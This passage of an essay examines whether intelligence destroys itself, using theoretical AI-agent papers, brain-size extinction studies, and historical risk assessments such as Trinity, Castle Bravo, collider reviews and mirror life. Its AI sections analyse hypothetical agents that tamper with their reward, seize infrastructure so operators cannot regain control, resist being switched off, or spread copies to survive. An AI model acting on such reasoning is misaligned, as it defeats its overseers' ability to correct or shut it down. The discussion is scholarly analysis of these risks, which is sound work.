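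Nobody could compute the pessimistic agent's decisions unless its set of models were very simple, and the proof assumes that the set includes the true model of the world. Cohen and Hutter present their agent as an ideal that usable systems might approximate.

### When an agent prefers to die

The curious learner dies by accident, though it may have every reason to live. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied when an agent would choose to die. They define death as the point after which the agent no longer observes or acts. In the mathematics of AIXI, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing. They prove that an agent of this kind treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

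Suppose an agent that knows its world well can work, sit idle or die. The table shows the reward per step for each option under three ways of setting the scale.

| Option | Original rewards | Living rewards lowered by 1 | All rewards lowered by 1, including death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sit idle | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Die | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With the original rewards, death is the worst option and the agent works. When the designer subtracts 1 from the rewards of a living agent, it still prefers working to sitting idle by the same margin of 0.6, but death becomes its best option. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an agent that knows its world. If all its rewards are negative, it will choose certain death whenever it can. If they are all zero or above, it will avoid certain death as long as some other action has a positive value.

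Subtracting the same number from every outcome normally doesn't change which one an agent chooses. It matters here because death isn't an explicit outcome, so its value stays at 0 while the other values fall. If the designer includes death as an outcome and lowers its reward too, as in the last column, the agent goes back to work. The reversal therefore results from how the designer represented death and is not evidence that intelligence leads to despair.

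Similar cases might arise without this mathematics, though. For example, a program might lose one point for every minute it spends on a puzzle and gain ten points for solving it. If it expects to need half an hour, its expected score is −20, so it would do better to switch itself off at once and score 0, if it can.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that wants to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of making itself ever more intelligent. They recognise that such an agent could also endanger others. A badly designed one might, for instance, decide that wrecking a power station is the quickest way to die.

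"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" also shows how an agent that wants to live could become careless. AIXI can learn from every experience except its own death, so each time it survives a risky step, it becomes more confident that the world is safe, even if it was only lucky.

Suppose an agent initially considers it equally likely that a habit is harmless or that it has a 10% chance of killing the agent each time. After surviving 20 repetitions, the agent gives the dangerous possibility a probability of 11%, and after 50 repetitions, 0.5%. Even if the habit is dangerous, the agent will grow less worried about it for as long as it survives. This is observer selection within a single agent. But the agent is not reasoning badly, because if half of all such habits were harmless, most of the agents that survived 50 repetitions would have harmless ones. And an agent that has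 never jumped off a cliff does not conclude from its long life that jumping is safe, since surviving without jumping is not evidence about the danger of jumping.

### Menezes's inert superintelligence

In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) illustrates the prediction in his title with an AI that solves a sliding puzzle of eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid. Its utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, gives 100 points for the solved puzzle and subtracts one point per move. If the AI can solve the puzzle in two moves, the best possible score is 98. If it can also rewrite the formula, it can make every arrangement of the tiles infinitely good. No solution can score higher than that, so Menezes argues that the AI will rewrite its formula and then do nothing more, leaving the tiles where they are.

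Menezes thinks this will eventually happen to any superintelligence with a utility function designed by humans. He argues that protecting the function will not help, because a superintelligence can by definition defeat protections that humans devise. He excludes systems produced by evolution, since those that stop trying to persist die out and those that keep trying remain.

In his view, a designed AI is dangerous while it is at least as intelligent as humans but not yet able to break the lock. Better locks may therefore increase the danger, because they give the AI more time to start an evolutionary process whose products would care about survival.

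The weak point is the premise that the AI would want to change its goal. When deciding whether to rewrite its formula, the AI can judge only by the original one. If it spends one move rewriting the formula and never solves the puzzle, the original formula gives this outcome a score of −1, compared with 98 for solving it. The AI may therefore be clever enough to break the lock but have no reason to. Similarly, a mother who wants her children to be well would not take a pill that made her perfectly happy whatever happened to them. Omohundro (2008) therefore argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from change.

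Menezes's argument is stronger if the AI's goal is the reward signal itself and solving the puzzle is only a means of getting it. Such an AI would gain by tampering with the signal, but it might not become inert afterwards. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent whose reward is whatever number an operator types on a keyboard. The agent might take over the keyboard, then try to control all infrastructure so that nobody could ever take it back. If the agent receives reward at every step and death gives a reward of 0, as in the work of Martin and colleagues, it has a strong reason to keep its power supply running. An AI would have no reason to protect itself only if its formula also counted being switched off as infinitely good.

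Even if Menezes is right, a superintelligence that becomes inert would be an example of self-termination, not a creative accident. His argument excludes evolved systems, so it gives no reason to expect the same of humans or any other species.

### Reasons to survive

Most goals seem to give an agent a reason to stay alive. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't do that if somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on, even if it has no fear of death or special interest in itself. The same reasoning applies to a machine that makes paper clips or one that looks for a cure for cancer. Omohundro (2008) describes such tendencies as drives that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

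An agent might also protect itself by making copies. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests that systems would want to spread their copies out in space, so that losing one would matter less. Each copy would usually still want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. An agent with many distant copies can let one of them pull an unknown lever without exposing the rest to a local accident, but this doesn't protect against a lever that could destroy all the copies at once.

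Staying in existence is useful for many open-ended goals, which makes deliberate self-termination less likely. But a program whose goal is to finish a task and then shut down has no reason to survive afterwards. An agent with only negative rewards may prefer to die, and an agent that expects a replacement to do its work better may accept being replaced.

Omohundro's argument implies that agents would have a motive for caution, but this motive would do much less to prevent accidents or wars than to prevent deliberate self-destruction. People generally want to live, yet American scientists failed to foresee how the lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb would react. A wish to survive can also cause conflict, for example if two agents can't trust each other and each decides to strike first for fear of being switched off.

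### Whether an AI would build its successor

The most dangerous invention for an advanced AI might be a way to make itself or another AI more intelligent. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual view that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can, because being smarter helps with almost any goal.

Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the standard reasons for humans to fear a more capable AI also apply to an AI that is considering building one. The AI need not feel fear for the argument to work, since it only has to act as if it did.

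Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it. The new AI starts to take apart the old one's hardware for its steel. When the old AI tries to stop it, the new one destroys its creator to keep collecting.

Giving the successor the same goal may not solve the problem. If the old AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with an exact copy of this goal will care only about the paper clips that the successor makes. The two will then compete for the same metal, and the successor is stronger. The old AI would have to link the two goals so that neither could be achieved without the other.

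Salib argued in an online discussion of his paper that an AI could face the same problem when it modifies its own program, even though it creates no separate successor. The modified AI might not share the original's goals, and it would then want to keep its new ones. He allowed an exception for an AI that understands its own workings well enough to foresee such a change and stop in time.

Whether the AI improves itself will depend on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, to see the danger of doing so, and to make sure that an improved version shares its goals. If it can improve itself before it can see the danger, it may do so without knowing the risk. If it sees the danger but cannot yet control the improved version's goals, it has a reason to wait until it can. Salib thinks an AI of roughly human ability would, like humans, see the danger but find the control problem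 hard. He therefore predicts that progress will pause for a time around the human level, at least if the decision is left to the AIs.

If this argument is right, capable agents can foresee when their own actions would cause a catastrophe and avoid those actions, contrary to the claim that intelligence destroys itself. But the argument could fail in several ways.

An AI might build a successor despite the risk that it won't share the AI's goal. Suppose the AI expects to make a million paper clips if it stays as it is. A successor would make a billion if it shared the goal and none if it did not. If the AI cares only about the total number of paper clips, it should build the successor as long as the chance of a shared goal is above 1 in 1,000. It has even less to lose if it expects its makers to replace it soon anyway.

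Some improvements may also be fairly unlikely to change the AI's goals. Running the same program on faster computers, for example, leaves its goal unchanged and could still make it much more capable. An AI that refused to redesign its own mind might therefore accept more hardware.

Competition might also lead each AI to build a successor, even if it would prefer that nobody did, for fear that a rival will build one first. Salib recognises this problem and suggests that similar pressures may explain why humans keep improving AI despite the risks. But he argues that AIs could cooperate more easily than humans, citing recent work in algorithmic game theory, which studies how programs behave when their interests conflict. His conclusion therefore depends on AIs being able both to see where an arms race leads and to avoid one better than humans can.

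Finally, an AI's reluctance matters only if the AI has some control over what happens. Its makers can build the next system themselves, as Salib points out, and they already use existing systems to help.

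## What the history of life shows about intelligence and survival

Most arguments about artificial agents concern machines that nobody has built, while the history of life shows how real organisms, most with small brains or none, have survived or died out over more than three billion years. Klotz makes the fullest recent use of this history to question whether general intelligence helps organisms survive.

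### Klotz's evolutionary argument

Klotz judges success by how long a lineage has lasted, to avoid favouring clever species. Cities and science would be a biased measure because general intelligence is good at producing them.

| Lineage | Approximate age |
|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria | 2.7 to 3.5 billion years |
| Nautiloids | 500 million years |
| Horseshoe crabs | over 450 million years |
| Sharks | over 400 million years |
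| Crocodilians | 250 million years |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years |

By this measure, horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as humans.

Klotz also treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. An asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76% of all species. Small animals that ate many kinds of food, or that lived in burrows or water, were the most likely to survive. The surviving mammals had modest brains, and mammal brains grew larger only afterwards, as mammals moved into habitats the dinosaurs had left empty. The extinction 252 million years ago wiped out about 81% of marine species, and small, unspecialised animals again did best. Klotz infers that intelligence may help a lineage exploit the opportunities after a catastrophe, but not survive the catastrophe itself.

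The existential risk paradox also involves a comparison with other species, since Klotz thinks general intelligence is the only survival strategy that endangers the species using it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz takes the short second interval as a sign that the danger follows predictably from intelligence, so he expects even a well-aligned AI to inherit it.

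### Bigger brains in birds and mammals

Klotz relies on two studies whose findings seem to conflict. In *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007) compared the yearly death rates of adult birds in 303 wild populations of 224 species. They also looked at relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller a brain is than expected for the animal's weight. A cockatoo, for example, weighs about as much as a spruce grouse but has a brain three to four times as large, according to Harvard University's *Big brains better for birds* (2007). Species with relatively larger brains had lower death rates. Sol and colleagues think a large brain helps an animal survive by letting it respond flexibly to new challenges. But whether a population grows also depends on how many young it raises, which adult death rates don't measure.

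Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, studied 474 mammal species. They scored each species from 0 to 4 by its category on the Red List, the international list of threatened species. They then used path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effect from its effects through other traits, and accounted for similarities between related species.

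The study found no direct effect of brain size on extinction risk across mammals as a whole. However, mammals with relatively large brains had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and both traits were associated with a higher risk of extinction. In a statistical check, the coefficients were 0.49 for length of pregnancy (95% interval 0.08 to 1.05) and 0.51 for age at weaning (0.16 to 0.81), measured in steps on the model's threat scale rather than percentages. With these traits included, the coefficient for brain size was 0.41, but its interval ran from −1.07 to 2.11, so the direct effect could have been harmful, beneficial or zero. Primates were an exception, because their larger brains were also directly linked to risk.

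Suppose that in a small-brained species, 60 of every 100 females survive each year and 60 new females grow up, so the population rises from 100 to 120. In a large-brained species, 95 survive and only 10 grow up, so the population rises to 105. If hunters then kill 10 of every 100 females in each species every year, the small-brained species still grows, to 110, but the large-brained one shrinks to 95 and will halve in about 14 years. The large-brained species is dying out even though each of its females still has a much better chance of surviving the year than a small-brained female does (85% against 50%).

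Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues' explanation for their result is roughly that large-brained mammals reproduce slowly and cannot easily breed faster when people kill more of them. Among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, those with longer pregnancies and later weaning were at greater risk. Among the 40 species that faced habitat loss but not exploitation, no trait had a clear effect, though this group may have been too small to show one.

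An experiment with guppies found a similar trade-off. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues report that guppies bred for large brains had 19% fewer offspring than those bred for small ones, but *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females survived better among predators. Large-brained males did not, possibly because they were also more colourful and so easier to see. In birds, by contrast, large brains do not seem to raise the risk of extinction, perhaps because parents have help feeding their young.

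Klotz is therefore right that a trait can help individuals and harm their species. But the mammals on the Red List are in danger largely because humans were intelligent enough to invent guns and clear forests, so their plight is not evidence that intelligence destroys the species that has it.

Earlier extinctions don't support a general rule that large brains are a burden either. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate changed rapidly and humans spread across the world. The living species had brains 83% larger than extinct species of similar body size. Some of this gap reflects the loss of whole groups with small brains, such as the giant ground sloths. The gap falls to 53% after allowing for the order a species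 belongs to, and to 14% after allowing for its place in the family tree. The last figure is the fairest comparison, and it still modestly favours large brains.

The biologist Abelson studied fossil carnivores from the last 40 million years and found that doubling the brain size of a small species, such as one the size of a weasel, was associated with much lower odds of extinction (UT Austin, *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores*). But he also found that living mammal species with relatively larger brains are more likely to be endangered (Stanford University, *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*). Abelson thinks humans have changed which animals die out. Whether a large brain helps a species survive seems to depend on what threatens it.

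### One species that is still alive

These studies measure brain size in animals that have never built a weapon or run an experiment. Our own species provides the only direct evidence about technological intelligence, and it is not extinct. Klotz accepts that 300,000 years is too short a record to settle the matter. He thinks another 100 million years of human survival would begin to count as evidence that general intelligence is valuable in the long run. Extinction within a few thousand years would, in his view, be a clear negative result, but it would still be only one result.

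The comparison of ages is also unfair. *Homo sapiens* is a single species, whereas sharks and cyanobacteria are large groups that have lost many species over time. Humans belong to an old group too, the mammals, which already existed when the asteroid struck. Klotz could reply that he is comparing how long each way of life has lasted, and that general intelligence is new. But its record is short because it began recently, not because it ended early, so the record doesn't show that general intelligence has less time left.

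Klotz also concedes that his examples of long-lived lineages are subject to survivorship bias. Nearly all species that ever lived are extinct, and nearly all of those lacked general intelligence. The oldest surviving lineages show that a lineage can last without general intelligence, but not that lacking it makes survival more likely.

The mass extinctions have a similar weakness as evidence, because no species with general intelligence has been through one. Klotz notes that intelligence is not among the traits that palaeontologists associate with survival, but it would also be missing if they had never tested for it. Intelligence has given humans some of the traits that are. The most consistent advantage was a wide geographic range, at least for groups of related species, and humans live on every continent. They also eat many kinds of food and can build shelters. On the other hand, they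 are large animals, and a civilisation of eight billion people may be much more fragile than a scattered population of foragers.

### Danger without intelligence

Even a species without intelligence can transform its planet without being able to predict the results, which is what worries Klotz about intelligence. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which made animal life possible but is poisonous to many microbes that live without it. They had no brain and could not plan or stop the change. The cyanobacteria themselves survived, so they are not an example of self-destruction.

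Janković and colleagues discuss the idea that living systems that destabilise their surroundings tend to be short-lived, so the ones we see are mostly those that left their surroundings stable. If so, self-destruction without intelligence could have been common and left few traces. Klotz can still say that no other known species has created so many separate threats to itself so quickly, but this is a weaker claim than that only intelligent species endanger themselves.

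The timing of human inventions is also ambiguous. By Klotz's dates, humans had no agriculture for about the first 97% of their history. If their intelligence was much the same throughout, it cannot have been enough to create the danger, and they also needed a way to accumulate knowledge over many generations. Klotz recognises that culture might let people pass on what they learn about avoiding catastrophe, but it also spreads dangerous techniques.

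### Stopping the next asteroid

Intelligence can also remove dangers. No earlier species could have deflected an asteroid, however large its brain. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection to his argument. He replies that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction, that intelligence creates new risks as well as removing old ones, and that so far it seems to have created new risks faster than it has brought them under control.

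The first reply is only partly convincing. In 2022, NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, but the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was far larger.

The other replies are stronger because mass extinctions are so rare. There have been five great ones in the last 445 million years, which gives a chance of roughly one in a million per century. Other natural dangers raise the total, but the risk from human inventions may be much higher. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts with a hazard of 0.1% a year, which comes to almost 10% over a century. That figure is an assumption, but even a risk a thousand times smaller would far outweigh the benefit of stopping the great extinctions. Intelligence would therefore improve a species' chances of survival only if the species first brought its own risks down to a very low level. It could then protect itself from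 disasters that horseshoe crabs can do nothing to prevent.

### Intelligence or human nature

Klotz also assumes that intelligence itself is the danger, whereas Janković and colleagues blame its combination with aggression, territoriality and tribal loyalty. They speculate that intelligent species with a safer ancestry could even be the majority.

Their extreme example comes from Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which a living ocean covers a planet and keeps its orbit stable. If all life on a planet formed one organism like this, it would have no rivals there to fight. They suggest that it might be especially good at solving coordination problems. It could still make a fatal mistake in an experiment, and no neighbour would be left to learn from that mistake.

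Intelligence and aggression are hard to separate as explanations in human history, because humans have both. But they fit different kinds of disaster. Tribal loyalty helps explain why states point nuclear missiles at each other, but not why the scientists behind the Castle Bravo test misjudged how lithium would react. Peaceful scientists could have made the same mistake, although they might never have built the bomb.

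Human aggression may also not be very unusual. Evolution involves competition for food, space and mates, so many intelligent species might inherit some form of rivalry. The danger could then be common among evolved species even if intelligence does not necessarily cause it.

### Minds with a different ancestry

The mammal studies give no reason to expect a more intelligent AI to die out sooner. The best evidence that large brains endanger mammals concerns long pregnancies and late weaning, which a computer program does not have. A program can also copy itself in minutes and keep the copies in different places.

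If Janković and colleagues are right, an AI without territorial or tribal instincts might also be less likely to destroy itself through conflict. But it could learn human patterns of rivalry from its training text. Two AIs might also fight simply because their goals conflict, and competing companies or states could build dangerous systems even if those systems had no tendency to compete.

If Klotz is right, a different ancestry would help much less. Klotz considers the objection that engineers might keep the benefits of general intelligence and leave out the danger. He replies that nobody has explained how to separate them, since any powerful ability to solve real-world problems can also cause harm. This is a good reason to expect that a capable AI could cause a catastrophe, but not that it eventually would, because an agent need not use every ability it has. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic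 agent could in theory avoid unprecedented disasters, but it would do so by leaving most new things to its mentor. This supports Klotz's suspicion that the benefits and dangers are hard to separate.

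## What the record of dangerous human experiments shows

Humans have sometimes suspected that an experiment could destroy them and tried to work out the odds before running it. As far as anyone knows, no other species has done this, so these cases are the most direct evidence about whether inventors foresee a danger and hold back.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, worried that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release more energy, which would make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. The hydrogen in water vapour might also fuse.

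Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was very low. Robert Oppenheimer still thought the danger serious enough to take a train to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that the two men concluded they needed more experiments. But when the first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had only their calculations to rely on.

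Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report the following year. Fusion heats the air, but electrons in the hot air give off X-rays, which carry energy away. The fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. The three men deliberately exaggerated the gains, for example by assuming that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic likely one. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but only bombs far larger than those then planned could have made the air hot enough for this to matter. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

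That work came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. Fusion turned out to be even less likely than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters why they were measuring the reactions.

The best-known number in this story, three in a million, is probably worthless as an estimate of the danger. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above that figure, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found neither the figure nor any results it could be derived from in the 1946 report. In 2000 he asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written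 that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected her. If so, one senior official thought he could accept a risk of three in a million during a war. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later.

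The physicist's fear led to a real check, and Compton said he would rather have lost the war than run a serious risk of ending humanity. But Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that secrecy ruled out external review and that the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord suggests that a second team could have analysed the problem independently, or a "red team" could have looked for the best arguments against going ahead.

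A similar fear arose in Germany, where the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission chain reaction was certain to stay under control. By Speer's account, Heisenberg gave no final answer. Hitler was not pleased by the possibility of an uncontrolled reaction, but he joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, Los Alamos made a serious mistake in a similar calculation, for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The predicted yield was 6 to 7 megatons according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and 5 to 6 according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

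The designers had counted only on lithium-6, about 40% of the lithium in the fuel. But fast neutrons can also split the rest, lithium-7, which produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Ord notes that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It contaminated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Nobody had held back, because nobody had foreseen the danger. Restraint came later, when public anger helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Weapon designers drew a different lesson from the accident and made lithium-7 the standard main ingredient of later American hydrogen bombs.

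Ord takes Castle Bravo as a warning about the earlier calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The scientists had spent much longer calculating Castle Bravo's yield, and they knew more about fusion by then. He therefore doubts that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation was below 1%.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the yield was a best guess and the ignition argument was a worst case with a margin for error. But exaggerating the effects you know about gives limited protection against one you have overlooked. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller overlooked the reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of this carbon in the atmosphere. The omission made no difference to whether the air would burn, but they could not have known that without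 considering the reaction.

### The collider reviews

Physicists who wanted to build particle colliders had no war to win, and they could publish their safety arguments for others to attack. The public debate began with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States and continued with the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. People feared three kinds of disaster:

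- A collision might produce a strangelet, a small clump of strange matter that would convert the Earth into more of the same.
- It might tip empty space into a more stable state, creating a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- It might make a black hole that would swallow the planet.

The main reassurance about colliders came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon, the stars and one another for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions were dangerous, they should have destroyed the Moon by now.

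Because the Moon is a stationary target, whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits keeps moving at high speed and may pass through without reacting. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave something almost at rest, which would have more opportunity to react. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, who assessed the risk for CERN, therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any strangelets made there would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside new stars and destroy them. Since astronomers see few stars exploding, such strangelets must be rare or harmless. Busza and colleagues, who reviewed the risk for Brookhaven, used the survival of the Moon, with more and less cautious assumptions.

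Kent's criticism concerned what these results meant. He multiplied each upper limit on the chance of disaster by a world population of six billion.

| Source of the limit | Greatest chance of disaster in ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Rate of exploding stars, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
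| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar and colleagues called their main result a safe and stringent limit, and said RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But a yearly risk equal to their limit would give a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Busza and colleagues at first said a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew such remarks after Kent objected. By then, as Kent understood it, the American government had authorised the collider based partly on the first version of their paper, and he knew of no attempt to get it authorised again.

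British rules on nuclear waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million risk per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. If killing six billion people is at least proportionally worse, a consistent policy would require a yearly extinction risk below about 1 in 10¹⁵. The main upper limit on the risk, based on exploding stars, is about two million times higher than that. Counting future generations would make the standard even stricter.

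De Rújula thought it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. A better objection is that Kent's standard ignores the benefits of the research, which might include discoveries that save lives. Kent accepts this in part, but he doubts that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, whatever physicists might learn from it.

None of this means that RHIC was dangerous. Kent stresses that an upper limit on the risk is not an estimate of it, and that the true risk is zero if current physics is right. He showed that the evidence from space alone was less reassuring than those who presented it had said. He did not examine the view of Busza and colleagues that the theoretical arguments were sufficient by themselves.

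The later review of black holes at the LHC was more careful. Giddings and Mangano made a series of arguments, each needed only if the previous one failed. They first argued that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If the black holes did not evaporate, those made by cosmic rays would be expected to keep an electric charge and so stop inside the Earth or the Sun, where any damage would already have happened. If they lost their charge, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or they would already have destroyed the dense dead stars that astronomers can still see.

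No physicist has published odds for such a disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), although in a talk Mangano mentioned a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A number that small raises a problem of its own, because the chance that physicists have made a mistake is much larger than 1 in 10⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows. A safety report tells us how likely a disaster is if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability we actually want is

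P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives P(X | A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, but not P(X | not A), the probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, and one in a thousand arguments of this quality has a serious flaw. The overall chance of disaster then depends almost entirely on how likely disaster is if the report's argument is flawed.

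| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues use the middle row as their example, which puts the danger at a thousand times the report's figure. The report alone cannot justify a total close to one in a billion. We would also need a separate reason to believe that the world is almost certainly safe even if the report is wrong.

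One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the rate of serious flaws. Journals in a large medical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but under one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Long arguments also have more steps that could contain an error. The calculation by Dar and colleagues takes around 30 steps, and if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

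Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where a flaw can be:

- **The theory.** In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old from how fast it loses heat, at a time when nobody knew that radioactivity also heats it.
- **The model.** The designers of Castle Bravo knew the relevant physics but left a reaction out.
- **The calculation.** NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

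Ord and colleagues think the same reasoning would not rule out everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, because nobody has suggested a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, and holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is right, the other 10% raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

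The weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as in the case of RHIC. After the collider had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real gap in the argument for its safety. When they repaired it, the estimated limit on the risk fell to less than 1 in 10¹² per year. A flaw in a safety report is therefore a reason to redo the work, but only weak evidence of danger.

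Further arguments help to the extent that they are independent. If three arguments each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a billion. The three layers of the LHC argument give less protection than that because they rely on some of the same physics.

### Mirror life

Collisions like those in particle colliders have happened many times in nature. As far as anyone knows, mirror life has never arisen naturally, and some of the scientists who hoped to create it have decided to stop.

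Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice it. Viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it, and it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to keep its numbers down.

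In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms, alongside a 299-page technical report. Several of them had regarded creating such organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds while analysing the risks, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recounts. They did not oppose work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and might make longer-lasting drugs.

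Nobody has ever seen a mirror bacterium, so it is uncertain how dangerous one would be. It would find less to eat than an ordinary bacterium, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. British science advisers have also noted that its reversed molecules might make it worse at infecting cells while helping it escape the immune system, according to a Russian-language news report, kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The scientists behind the warning think nobody should create one until there is convincing evidence that it would be safe.

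Scientific bodies have since produced advice, but no binding rules have followed. The same news report mentions a 2026 warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers that self-replicating mirror cells could have catastrophic effects in some scenarios, and an international conference on the subject in Singapore that September. In July 2026, the American research institute RAND published a strategy to stop anyone creating mirror life. It recommends that the United States seek agreement with China and other scientific powers, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) noted the same month that governments had not yet set out policies on mirror life.

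Mirror life is the clearest of the four cases in which inventors foresaw a danger and held back, and it counts against the idea that they never do. But holding back was easy in this case. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that mirror life is perhaps 10 to 30 years away, so the scientists gave up something they could not yet make. They also kept the part of the field most likely to produce useful drugs, and no enemy was trying to create mirror life first.

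Holding back may become harder as the technology improves. Some laboratories have said they want to build a working mirror cell, and a laboratory that does not believe the warning could go ahead while everyone else abstains. RAND's strategy calls for action before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. If it is impossible, people could not learn from a first accident as they did from Castle Bravo.

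### What survival can prove

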